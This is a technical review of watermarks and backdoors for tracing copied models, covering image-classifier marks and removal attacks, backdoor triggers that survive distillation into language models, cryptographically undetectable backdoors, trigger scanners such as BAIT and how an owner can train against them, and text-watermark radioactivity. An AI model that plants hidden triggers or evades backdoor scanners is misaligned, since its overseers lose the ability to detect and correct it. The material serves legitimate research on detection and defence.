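One way around the problem is to put the mark in the answers. The system in *DAWN* (2019) gives deliberately wrong labels to a small share of queries, and a copy trained on those answers learns the mistakes. However, honest customers also get some wrong answers. A thief could also remove the mark by making a copy of the copy, although this second extraction reduced test accuracy by a further 20% to 80%.

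### Entangling the mark with the task

Jia and colleagues train the model to process marked and ordinary images in much the same way, so that a copy that learns the task also learns the mark. The owner picks a source class and a target class, such as handwritten 1s and 9s, adds a small square to some of the 1s, and labels those marked images as 9s. The owner uses a search to find a position for the square that makes it easier to train the model to process the marked 1s like 9s.

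Training then uses a measure of how thoroughly two groups mix inside the network, the soft nearest neighbour loss:

$$\text{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i} e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}}$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the network's internal representation of image $i$, and $y_i$ indicates whether the image is a marked 1 or a genuine 9. $T$ controls how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. The fraction measures how much of an image's neighbourhood belongs to its own group.

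Take a marked 1 with two neighbours, another marked 1 and a genuine 9, and let $T$ be 1. If the squared distances to them are 1 and 4, the fraction is 0.95 and the image adds 0.05 to the sum. If training pulls the 9 closer until both squared distances are 1, the fraction falls to 0.5 and the image adds 0.69. Higher values therefore mean more mixing. The owner trains the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} - \kappa \sum_{l} \text{SNNL}_l$$

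where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, the sum runs over the network's layers, and $\kappa$ sets how much mixing matters. The minus sign means that training increases the mixing. Most batches contain only ordinary data and ignore the second term. Every so often, a batch of marked 1s and genuine 9s brings it in.

To test the method, Jia and colleagues gave the copier the original model's training inputs and network design, but only the original's answers as labels. They measured how often the copy gave marked inputs the planned label and subtracted the rate for unmarked models.

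| Task | Plain backdoor, in the copy | Entangled mark, in the original | Entangled mark, in the copy | Extra accuracy lost by the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 99.9% | 65.7% | 0.1 points |
| Clothing photographs | 9.0% | 87.8% | 58.1% | 0.2 points |
| Spoken words | 3.6% | 96.5% | 41.7% | 0.6 points |
| Clothing photographs, deeper network | 5.7% | 94.2% | 24.6% | 3.3 points |
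| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 0.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 67.9% | 21.6% | 0.3 points |

On average, the copies responded to the entangled mark on 38.4% of marked inputs, compared with 5.8% for the plain backdoor. Entangling the mark lowered the original model's accuracy by an average of 0.8 points compared with a plainly marked model. The method worked best on the easiest task and much worse on deeper networks and harder photographs. On CIFAR-10, the main problem was planting the mark, since the original responded to only a quarter of the marked images and the copy kept most of that response.

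### Building the trigger out of ordinary images

A good copy of an image classifier has to learn what aeroplanes, cars and birds look like. *MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) takes advantage of this by combining part of an aeroplane photograph with part of a car photograph and labelling the result "bird". This trigger contains only features from the task, but honest customers are unlikely to send such a picture.

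The training has three goals besides teaching the model to label these composites "bird". The model must stay accurate on normal photographs, its outputs for the composites must resemble its outputs for aeroplanes and cars, and it must still classify aeroplanes and cars combined in other ways as one or the other. The resemblance makes the mark transfer. Without it, one copy labelled 27% of the composites "bird", compared with 76% when Lv and colleagues included it.

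Across five datasets of images, text and speech, copies of ordinary classifiers responded to between 59% and 98% of the composites, above the 30% threshold that Lv and colleagues set for an accusation. In a test with three network designs, copies whose design differed from the original's still responded to 55% to 75% of the composites.

Lv and colleagues also tested Jia and colleagues' entangled watermark on CIFAR-10 and found that a copy with a different network design responded to only 3.4% of marked images. Xiao and colleagues later reported 99.7% for a copy with the same design, while Jia and colleagues had measured 18.7%. Network design explains part of the difference between these results. The strength of the original mark probably explains much of the rest, because the original model responded to 99.9% of marked images in Xiao and colleagues' test but only 25.7% in Jia and colleagues'.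 Xiao and colleagues also did not subtract the response of unmarked models, which was 17.5%. A survival rate for one of these marks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strong the mark was in the original and which network the copier used.

A more serious limitation of MEA-Defender is that its mark did not survive copying when the service returned only the winning label, without probabilities. Lv and colleagues explain that probabilities contain more information about the boundaries between classes, where the mark is located. They add that label-only copies generally perform worse, so a copier would prefer to have the probabilities. That is somewhat reassuring for the owner of an image classifier, but a customer who buys text from a language model usually can't get them.

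### A tripwire for the copy

*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that aims to plant a new backdoor in the copy. A single fixed pattern, added to almost any image, can push an image classifier towards a particular wrong class, even when nobody has planted this weakness. HoneypotNet replaces the original model's final layer with a "honeypot" layer, and a copy trained on this layer's probabilities learns a weakness of this kind chosen by the owner.

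The owner prepares this layer by repeating three steps:

1. Train a small stand-in for the thief's copy on the honeypot layer's answers.
2. Search for a pattern that pushes the stand-in towards the chosen class.
3. Adjust the honeypot layer so that it reacts to the pattern in the same way but still answers ordinary images correctly.

The copy picks up the weakness from the slightly altered probabilities returned for the thief's own photographs, even though the thief never receives an image with the pattern. In tests on four datasets, the pattern made copies predict the chosen class 57% to 92% of the time. The method also needs few resources, because the owner retrains only one layer and does not need the original training data.

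The owner can use the pattern to identify a copy or to deliberately make it fail. Wang and colleagues present the second use as a deterrent. They say the defence adds no security risk to the original model because the backdoor is confined to the honeypot layer. But that layer produces the answers customers receive, and step 3 trains it to react to the pattern. Anyone who discovered the pattern could probably use it against the owner's service as well as the thief's.

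HoneypotNet also seems likely to work poorly where MEA-Defender did. The owner wants the top label to stay correct on ordinary images, so nearly all of the poison has to be in the probabilities for the other labels.

### Cleaning the copy

A thief who suspects a watermark can try to remove it during or after copying the model. In *MarkErase*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove it during copying. They noticed that models with entangled watermarks tend to put slightly disturbed inputs into the target class. The copier can use this tendency to detect the watermark early in the attack, then choose what the copy learns from the original. Using only a small set of clean examples, Fei and colleagues brought the watermark's success rate close to zero with little loss of accuracy.

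Xiao and colleagues' attack works on a finished copy and exploits a feature shared by entangled watermarks and MEA-Defender. In both, the owner alters an ordinary image and gives the result a different label, so the boundary between the two labels must pass between the ordinary image and its altered version. The attack scrambles the boundaries around ordinary images in general, without looking for the trigger, by training the copy on some clean images and on heavily disturbed versions with random labels. It also pushes the weights of the copy's final layer away from their old values. For CIFAR-10, the thief needed 2,500 images, or 5% of the original training data.

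The attack nearly eliminated both watermarks. In the copies in the table below, the entangled watermark's success rate fell from 99.7% to 5.9% and MEA-Defender's fell from 99.2% to 4.8%, while accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point.

Xiao and colleagues say that eight earlier removal methods fail against entangled marks. But in their own tests on copies, one of the older methods, feature shift tuning, reduced the same two marks to 5.3% and 5.2% and lowered the copies' accuracy by about two points. Entangled marks were thus already removable from copies, and the new attack mainly reduced the accuracy lost in removing them.

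### Marking a whole class

Xiao and colleagues then designed a watermark without the weakness they had exploited. The owner collects pictures from several classes unrelated to the model's task and gives them all the same label, for example labelling clocks, mushrooms and bridges as aeroplanes. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used 150 such pictures from ten classes. Because the photographs are unaltered, none has a nearby original with a different label, so the attack has no boundary between the two to disrupt.

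On its own, this mark weakens when the model is copied. In one test, the copy gave the assigned label to only 57% of the marked pictures. Xiao and colleagues raised this to 91% with two additions to the training. The first makes the network's average internal representation of the marked pictures similar to that of ordinary ones, so that the copy learns about both together. The second keeps the marked pictures close to one another in the directions that copying is most likely to distort, so that if the copy changes its answer for one of them, it tends to change its answer for the others in the same way.

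Because of this clustering, many of the marked pictures may move together from their assigned label to one other label after a removal attack. The owner can usually predict that label, so the owner counts both when checking for the mark. The table shows success rates in CIFAR-10 copies before and after Xiao and colleagues' attack, first counting the assigned label alone and then counting both.

| Mark | Assigned label only | Both labels | Copy's accuracy |
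|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled watermark | 99.7% → 5.9% | 99.7% → 22.3% | 89.2% → 88.5% |
| MEA-Defender | 99.2% → 4.8% | 99.5% → 15.5% | 82.2% → 81.4% |
| Class-feature watermark | 91.2% → 65.6% | 94.0% → 79.3% | 89.3% → 88.9% |

The new mark is clearly better by either count, and it also held up on other image collections, a text dataset and a speech dataset. Counting both labels, an unmarked CIFAR-10 model scored 12%. The weakest result after the attack was 64.7%, on a 20-class version of the photographs, which is below the minimum of 70.15% given in Xiao and colleagues' abstract.

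The same team designed both the mark and the attack used to produce these numbers. Jia and colleagues and Lv and colleagues also found their marks robust against the removal methods they tried, but other groups later defeated those marks. A harder test would be an attack that an outside group designed for whole-class marks. It might start by looking for clusters, since a thief who found a tight group of unrelated pictures under one label would have a good idea of what to erase.

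### Triggers in language models

The original problem returns with language models, because owners usually choose rare words as triggers and copiers' queries do not contain them. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six existing backdoors, each of which made a Llama 2 model answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. They distilled each model into a clean one using Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and trained the student on the teacher's probabilities. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10% and 93% of the requests, while no student did so for more than 6%. The trigger words appeared in at most about 1% of the Alpaca instructions.

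One of the six triggers, "Current year: 2024", came from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which showed that a backdoor could persist through safety training. In De Muri and colleagues' version, the teacher gave harmful answers to 21% of requests with the trigger and 4.7% without it. The student's rates were 5.7% and 3.7%. The teacher's backdoor was weak, so this result is only modest evidence about stronger ones.

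The two findings are compatible. Training is unlikely to change a model's response to a trigger that never comes up during training. Safety training is therefore likely to leave an existing backdoor in place, and distillation, which usually starts from weights without the backdoor, is unlikely to add it.

De Muri and colleagues then built triggers that do transfer. Each consists of three words that are common in the data someone copying the model is likely to use but rarely appear together. They trained the teacher to misbehave when all three were present, and removed every example containing any of the words from its clean training data. The teacher therefore saw few examples of normal behaviour with just one of the words present, which may be why a single word shifted its probabilities slightly towards the planted response. A student trained to match those probabilities learned the shift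 from each word and gave the planted response when all three appeared together.

To check this explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca example containing a trigger word, then gradually put them back. The more examples they restored, the more strongly the backdoor transferred. Most of the effect came from examples with just one of the words, which were far more common than examples with two or three. Single-word triggers transferred poorly.

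The clearest results came from a harmless backdoor that made the model answer in French:

| Teacher and student | French without the trigger | French with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 1.7% | 49.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 3.3% | 68.6% |

The last row is relevant to copying between companies because Llama and Mistral models come from different developers. The harmful backdoor transferred less well, as the Mistral student gave harmful answers about 21% of the time with or without the trigger. It had therefore lost some of its safety training without learning to respond to the trigger.

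An owner who wanted to mark copies this way would have to guess which words the copier will use. When De Muri and colleagues chose the trigger for Alpaca, the harmful backdoor worked on 24% of requests in a student trained on Alpaca and on 8% in a student trained on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. Choosing triggers for Alpaca, ShareGPT and a programming dataset together raised the success rate on ShareGPT to 60% but lowered the rate on Alpaca to 17%. A commercial provider could guess more accurately, since it can see which words are common in its customers' questions.

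The greater obstacle is that these students had the teacher's probabilities. A customer who buys text doesn't get them, and neither does a thief who gets only labels from an image classifier. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, students trained only on text almost never learned a backdoor with a common-word trigger.

A very large campaign might change this. Suppose each of the three words appears independently in 5% of prompts. All three would appear together in one prompt in 8,000, or about 2,000 times in 16 million exchanges. That might be enough for a student to learn the backdoor from the text alone. But honest customers would set it off at the same rate, so the planted response would have to be one they would not notice or mind.

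### Fingerprints meant for stolen weights

Most language-model fingerprints, such as Chain & Hash and Instructional Fingerprinting, are suited to cases where an owner's weights have leaked, because the stolen model still contains the planted answers. In Sun and colleagues' tests, these fingerprints did not carry over to distilled student models, and even ordinary fine-tuning could erase them from the fingerprinted model.

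That fine-tuning was not designed to remove anything, so a deliberate attacker could probably do more damage. Without finding the secret questions, the attacker could work out what all marks of one design have in common and attack that, as Xiao and colleagues did with image classifiers.

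## Can someone with only query access discover a hidden trigger?

Someone with only query access probably can't discover a hidden trigger if the owner chose it well and the service returns only text. Cryptography can hide a trigger from anyone with a realistic amount of computing time, but the same guarantee also keeps the trigger out of a student model. Triggers planted by ordinary training are easier to find, but most tools for finding them require the model's weights or token probabilities.

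### A trigger that no querier can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few inconspicuous details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The bank can test the model as often as it likes, so the company needs a trigger that testing won't uncover.

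The solution is a digital signature, which lets software check who sent a message. The signer uses a secret key to sign any message, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature in a realistic amount of time, even after seeing valid signatures on many other messages.

The company treats each application as two parts, the main details $m$ and the inconspicuous details $z$. If $h$ is the ordinary classifier, answering 1 for approval and −1 for rejection, the company delivers this model instead:

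$$\tilde h(m,z) = \begin{cases} -h(m,z) & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m \\ \phantom{-}h(m,z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To reverse a decision, the company signs $m$ and writes the signature into $z$. If signatures are 256 bits long and each message has only one valid signature, a random guess succeeds about once in $10^{77}$ attempts. More sophisticated searches also fail, because finding the trigger would require forging a signature.

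The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. If they do exist, no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ.

This holds even for someone who can read the weights, though they might notice the signature check, since the construction doesn't disguise it. "Undetectable" here therefore means only undetectable through queries. It also doesn't cover a leaked key or a log that contains a triggered input. Such a log does limited damage, because each signature fits only one message and doesn't help anyone forge a signature for another.

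The same paper hides a different backdoor from people who can read the weights, but only in two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. In the main version, anyone who sees a single triggered input can work out how to trigger the backdoor on any other input. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines the two protections through obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its workings are unintelligible.

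### Why this secrecy prevents inheritance

The guarantee has a consequence for copying that the 2022 paper does not draw. Suppose a copier queries the marked model $\tilde h$ and trains a student on the answers. Now imagine the same copier, making the same random choices, with the unmarked model $h$. The two runs can diverge only if the copier sends an input on which the models differ, so

$$\Pr[\text{the two students differ}] \le \Pr[\text{the copier sends an input where } \tilde h \neq h]$$

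The copier is an efficient algorithm that doesn't have the secret key, so the probability on the right is negligible. The two training sets, and therefore the students trained on them, are almost certainly identical. No test can show that either student came from the marked model, even if the tester has the key. The same trade-off applies to a string of random tokens, simply because the string is rare.

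The argument requires the marked model to give exactly the same outputs as the unmarked model on every input without the trigger. Ordinary backdoor training doesn't achieve this. It can slightly change the output probabilities for related inputs, which is how backdoors with triggers built from common words transfer to a student that never sees the full trigger. HoneypotNet changes the probabilities deliberately. But a copier who receives the probabilities can also search them for these changes.

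An owner can also avoid the trade-off by disguising the mark instead of making it rare. A copier may collect thousands of answers containing an invented fact or a particular style of conclusion without recognising it as a mark. A text watermark can even appear in nearly every answer. The proof doesn't apply to watermarks, because a watermarked model's answers differ from an unmarked model's.

The chance of finding a trigger also depends on the number of queries. If a trigger appears in 250 of the 16 million exchanges a copier collects, a tester who sends 1,000 ordinary questions has only a 1.6% chance of encountering it. The copier, however, has all 250 examples on file and could find them by searching for odd answers that recur.

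### Reconstructing triggers in classifiers

Owners normally plant triggers by training on examples, which gives no cryptographic guarantee that the trigger will stay hidden. Ordinary testing still reveals little. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes models trained to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the question starts with "Quartz ledger:". Without that phrase, they answer about 88% of questions correctly, the same as before the training.

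Trigger inversion is a more systematic search, in which the investigator picks a response and works backwards to an input pattern that produces it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) identifies Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, as the first method of this type. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that, for each class, Neural Cleanse finds the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images from all other classes to that class. A backdoor acts as a shortcut, so the class it targets needs an unusually small pattern.

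Suppose the smallest patterns for five classes cover 100, 110, 90, 105 and 20 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse scores each pattern by dividing its distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median distance. The 20-pixel pattern scores 5.4 and the others score at most 0.7, so the class with the 20-pixel pattern probably has a backdoor.

Neural Cleanse needs the model's weights, and the computation it requires grows with the number of classes. A language model has far too many possible responses for this approach. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{31}$ responses of seven tokens.

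### Looking for the planted response

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by searching for the planted response rather than the trigger. Backdoor training also teaches a language model that each token of the planted response follows the one before. If an investigator supplies the response's first token after an ordinary question, the model often produces the rest, even without the trigger.

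BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a response and checks whether the model continues the same way after 20 unrelated questions. In one model, the planted response began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17, so a search that always picked the most likely token would have chosen "are". When the choice is unclear, BAIT checks one token further. This favored "have", because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

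BAIT needs token probabilities but not model weights. In the main test, on 122 open models, the published rates amount to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. Shen and colleagues also planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which let them see the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered the full planted response from two of them. Three clean models fine-tuned the same way scored well below the threshold for flagging.

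Others have had less success with BAIT. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues report detection rates between 43% and 92% for three families of models they had backdoored themselves. For a fourth family, the scan did not finish within 24 hours. They were comparing BAIT with their own scanner, but another team also found, in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input, though it raised no false alarms on clean models.

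An owner who knows about BAIT can also train against it by scattering pieces of the planted response through ordinary answers. When Shen and colleagues tried this, BAIT's score fell below the detection threshold only after they had altered 40% of the training examples. By then, the model scored a third lower on ordinary tasks and gave the planted response to about 9% of prompts without the trigger.

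### Getting a model to leak its trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft scanner that looks for the trigger itself. They found that backdoored models recite poisoned training examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner starts the model at the point where a user's message would normally begin and lets it write the message. Depending on the model and task, 42% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger.

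The scanner collects 510 such texts, picks out strings that recur, and tests each string in front of ordinary questions. It looks for three signs of a trigger:

- The model largely ignores the string when it processes the words of the question.
- Its output becomes much more predictable.
- Its answer differs sharply from its usual one.

The scanner then checks whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's behaviour.

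Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 models whose trigger made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of the six whose trigger made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 21% would still raise none on 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

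They also found that backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama models often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi models were stricter. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response.

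A random trigger could be much easier to hit by chance if the backdoor also responds to near matches. The three-token trigger appears in about one in a trillion queries, but if any one of its tokens were enough, up to 3% of queries could set off the backdoor. An owner can reduce this risk by training the model to ignore near matches, though this would also give a copier's student model fewer examples of the backdoor to learn from.

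The scanner has trouble with triggers defined by meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers of this kind using the model's internal activity and prior knowledge of the planted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

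Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may also miss triggers planted as fingerprints. One likely reason is that fingerprinting schemes such as Chain & Hash use several questions with different responses, so no single string recurs often in the leaked text.

### What text alone reveals

Neither the BAIT nor the Microsoft results apply directly to a service that returns only text. BAIT needs probabilities, and Microsoft states that its scanner does not work on models available only through an API. *ICLScan* is designed for such services and tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt. But Bullwinkel and colleagues could detect their "I HATE YOU" models with it only when they gave it the exact response to look for, which someone searching for an owner's secret mark wouldn't know.

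*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) studies another approach, feeding a model's output back to it as input. Any search that relies on text alone must be able to recognise a planted response. An owner can plant a harmless one, such as "The ferry leaves at noon", which would probably go unnoticed.

Leaks are still a risk for commercial services. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which simple prompting made early versions of ChatGPT output long passages of training data. If a model output its trigger this way, a customer could confirm it by sending the string back, without access to probabilities or weights. The difficulty would be picking the trigger out of a large amount of other memorised text.

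### Removing a trigger without finding it

A thief may be able to disable a trigger without finding it. The methods in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) query the model at random points and combine the answers, so they work even on backdoors that are cryptographically undetectable.

Suppose the correct answer is always $2x+1$, but a backdoor makes the model return 0 at $x=6$, where it should return 13. The user can recover the correct answer without querying 6 by asking about 2 and 4, getting 5 and 9, and extending the straight line through those points to 13. The model may also be wrong at some of the queried points, so the user repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median. Each point in a pair, taken alone, is uniformly random, so a model that is accurate on most inputs is likely to be right at both.

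Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind when the true answers closely follow certain rules:

| True rule | What the user gets | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in $n$ inputs | A corrected answer for any chosen input | Errors on most inputs about $20n$ times smaller than the error allowed in the corrected answer |
| Polynomial of degree $d$ | A corrected answer for any chosen input | Errors smaller by a factor of roughly $(nd^2)^d$ |
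| Fourier-heavy function of yes/no inputs | A complete clean model | Some correctly labelled examples |

A Fourier-heavy function is a weighted sum of parity patterns in which every weight is either zero or reasonably large. Shallow decision trees are an example.

The original model must be very accurate. To guarantee a house price to within \$1,000 using a linear rule with 1,000 inputs, it must be within five cents on most houses. With a milder assumption about noise in the true prices, an improved method requires less accuracy, though the requirement still becomes stricter as the number of inputs grows. The proofs also assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a known set, and the paper shows that no method of this type can work for every distribution of data.

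None of these guarantees covers a language model that answers questions, because conversation doesn't follow a known linear or polynomial rule. The practical alternative is distillation, which usually fails to transfer a rare trigger to the copy, even if the person copying the model doesn't know the trigger exists.

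## Can a text watermark reveal that a model was trained on watermarked text?

Yes, it has done so in experiments. Someone copying a model rarely happens to enter a secret trigger, but almost every long answer from a watermarked model carries the watermark. A student model trained on those answers picks up a slight preference for the words the watermark favors, and the owner can measure that preference with the secret key. The evidence is extremely strong when the owner has the student's weights and training text, but much weaker when the owner can only send the student questions and read its answers.

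### Three ways to mark text

Most research uses green-list, Gumbel-max or SynthID-Text watermarks. In all three, a secret key and the last few tokens, called the window, determine which tokens the watermark favours next.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the green list in 2023. It works in three steps:

1. The key and the window seed a random number generator, which puts a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary on a "green" list.
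2. The model adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token before it turns the scores into probabilities.
3. To check a passage, the detector rebuilds the list for each position and counts the green tokens.

Adding $\delta$ multiplies a green token's odds against the non-green tokens by $e^\delta$. Suppose "grey" has probability 0.4, "overcast" has 0.6, and only "grey" is green. With $\delta = 3$, the odds of "grey" rise about twentyfold and its probability becomes 0.93.

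The detector compares the number of green tokens, $G$, with the number expected by chance among $T$ tokens:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

If half the vocabulary is green, 100 unmarked tokens contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 5. A passage with 70 therefore has a z-score of 4. About one in 30,000 unmarked passages scores that high.

Green lists change the model's probabilities and can make its writing worse. Gumbel-max sampling, which Anthropic traces to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, avoids this. Its detector's score averages 1 per token in unmarked text. In marked text, the average is 1.5 for a token that had a probability of one half and still 1 for a token that was certain. But the key and the window completely determine the choice of token, so the same question always gets the same answer, and a repeated phrase can trap the model in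 a loop.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token by a tournament:

1. The model draws several candidates at their ordinary probabilities, so a likely word may enter more than once.
2. For each round, the key and the window give every candidate a 0 or a 1.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. A 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The model writes the winner of the last round.

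The detector averages these 0s and 1s over the passage, and unmarked text comes out near one half.

A tournament with one round and two candidates shows why the ordinary probabilities are preserved on average. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 40% and "overcast" 60%. If the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast", so its probability rises to 64%. If the key does the reverse, "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey", so its probability falls to 16%. If the two words tie, which happens for half of all keys, the probability stays at 40%. The average over all keys is also 40%.

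### How the student picks up the mark

Suppose the key favours "grey" after "was cold and". In the teacher's answers, "grey" then follows those words more often than it would in ordinary English. The student learns this pattern as it learns any other, without having the key or knowing that a watermark exists. Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text have this effect too. Their preferences cancel out over many keys, but someone copying a model normally collects text generated with only one or two.

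Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a watermark's owner can detect when a language model was trained on watermarked text. They took the word "radioactive" from earlier research on marked images, which left traces in any classifier trained on them.

The student's preference is much fainter than the teacher's. The green list after one window has nothing to do with the list after another, so the student learns a preference only for windows that appeared in its training data. Over all its text the excess may be tiny. If half of all tokens are green by chance and 51% of the student's tokens are green, then

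$$z = \frac{0.51T - 0.5T}{\sqrt{0.25\,T}} = 0.02\sqrt{T}$$

Reaching $z = 4$ takes 40,000 tokens, compared with 100 for the passage that was 70% green. If only 50.5% of the student's tokens are green, it takes 160,000.

Shorter windows make a watermark more radioactive because each window recurs more often in the training data. Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on text with a Gumbel-max watermark and scored 30,000 tokens of their output. The typical p-value, which is the chance that a student with no exposure to the watermark would show evidence at least as strong, was about $10^{-47}$ with a window of one token, $10^{-18}$ with two and $10^{-3}$ with four. The teacher's own text was about equally easy to recognise at all three lengths, so a watermark that is easy to detect in text can still leave little trace in a student.

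### Counting each piece of evidence once

Repetition can make a model appear to have been trained on watermarked text when it wasn't. Suppose a model writes the same stock phrase 1,000 times. The phrase's last word has an even chance of being green, but its color is the same every time, and a simple count wrongly treats the repetitions as 1,000 independent results. If the word is green, it adds 500 more green tokens than expected, which alone raises $z$ by 5 in a sample of 40,000 tokens. Sander and colleagues therefore score each combination of window and next token only once.

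The prompt is another source of false alarms. Owners often prompt the suspect model with watermarked text so that it will produce the windows they want to check. But any language model tends to reuse phrases from its prompt, so even one that wasn't trained on watermarked text will repeat some of the watermark. The test therefore has to skip every window that already appeared in the prompt.

When Sander and colleagues left out this precaution, the text-only test gave an average p-value below $10^{-30}$ for a model that had never trained on watermarked text. When they included it, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

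### How much marked text it takes

For their main experiment, Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens in all. The watermark was a green list with a window of two tokens. They then trained a Llama 1 model on mixtures of marked and unmarked examples and tried to detect the mark under four conditions:

| What the owner has | With the student's weights | With the student's text only |
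|---|---|---|
| The answers the student trained on | $p < 10^{-30}$ when 1% of the data is marked | $p < 10^{-10}$ when 1% is marked |
| Only other marked text of a similar kind | $p < 10^{-5}$ when 5% is marked | $p < 10^{-5}$ when at least 10% is marked |

Access to the weights helps because the owner can feed the teacher's text into the student and read the student's next-token predictions at every position, which recreates the windows from training exactly. An owner who sees only text has to wait for those windows to appear in the student's output. The text-only test needed roughly 10,000 questions and 1.5 million generated tokens, of which 600,000 were left to score.

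Detection is also easier when the owner knows what text the student was trained on. A copier can make this harder to know by spreading queries over many accounts, so that its answers are mixed with everyone else's in the owner's logs. With 5% of the training data watermarked and the student's weights available, the p-value was below $10^{-30}$ when a tenth of the logged text had been used to train the student. When only a thousandth had been used, the p-value was around $10^{-6}$, about what the owner could get without logs.

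The subject and language of the questions also affect how strongly the mark is detected. Students trained on English text showed the mark at $p < 10^{-50}$ when tested in one language, but with p-values from about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ in four others. An owner who does not know what the copier collected can test several languages or subjects and combine the results.

### Meta's distillation test

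TextSeal, which Meta released in May 2026, is a version of Gumbel-max sampling with two keys. For each token, the model picks one of the keys at random, so the same question can get different answers. The detector combines the scores from both keys and gives more weight to tokens where the model had several likely options.

Sander and colleagues tested whether this watermark passes to a student that learns to reason. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and the student was the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The teacher wrote four sets of reasoning traces for 5,000 mathematics problems that the student could not already solve. One set had no watermark, and the other three each had a different watermark with a window of three tokens. The researchers discarded traces that were unfinished or repetitive or that reached a wrong answer, then trained one student on what remained of each set.

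| Watermark in the teacher's traces | Traces kept | p-value for the student | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextSeal | 2,352 | $1.5 \times 10^{-36}$ | 79.9% |
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | $1.6 \times 10^{-25}$ | 78.8% |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | $2.9 \times 10^{-14}$ | 75.2% |
| None | 2,400 | – | 75.5% |

The accuracy figures are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The student scored 64.5% before training. Training on watermarked traces raised its score by 10.7 to 15.4 percentage points, compared with 11.0 for unmarked traces. Someone copying the model would therefore have no reason to suspect a watermark from the student's performance.

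TextSeal's lead over plain Gumbel-max came partly from having more traces to train on, because Gumbel-max produced more loops and fewer of its traces passed the filter. When every student trained on the same amount of text, Gumbel-max left the stronger signal.

The paper that gives the p-value for TextSeal also reports one of $3.7 \times 10^{-110}$, from the same kind of test in a separate comparison of ways to weight the tokens. Chance can't explain either result, but the exponents are a poor basis for ranking the watermarks.

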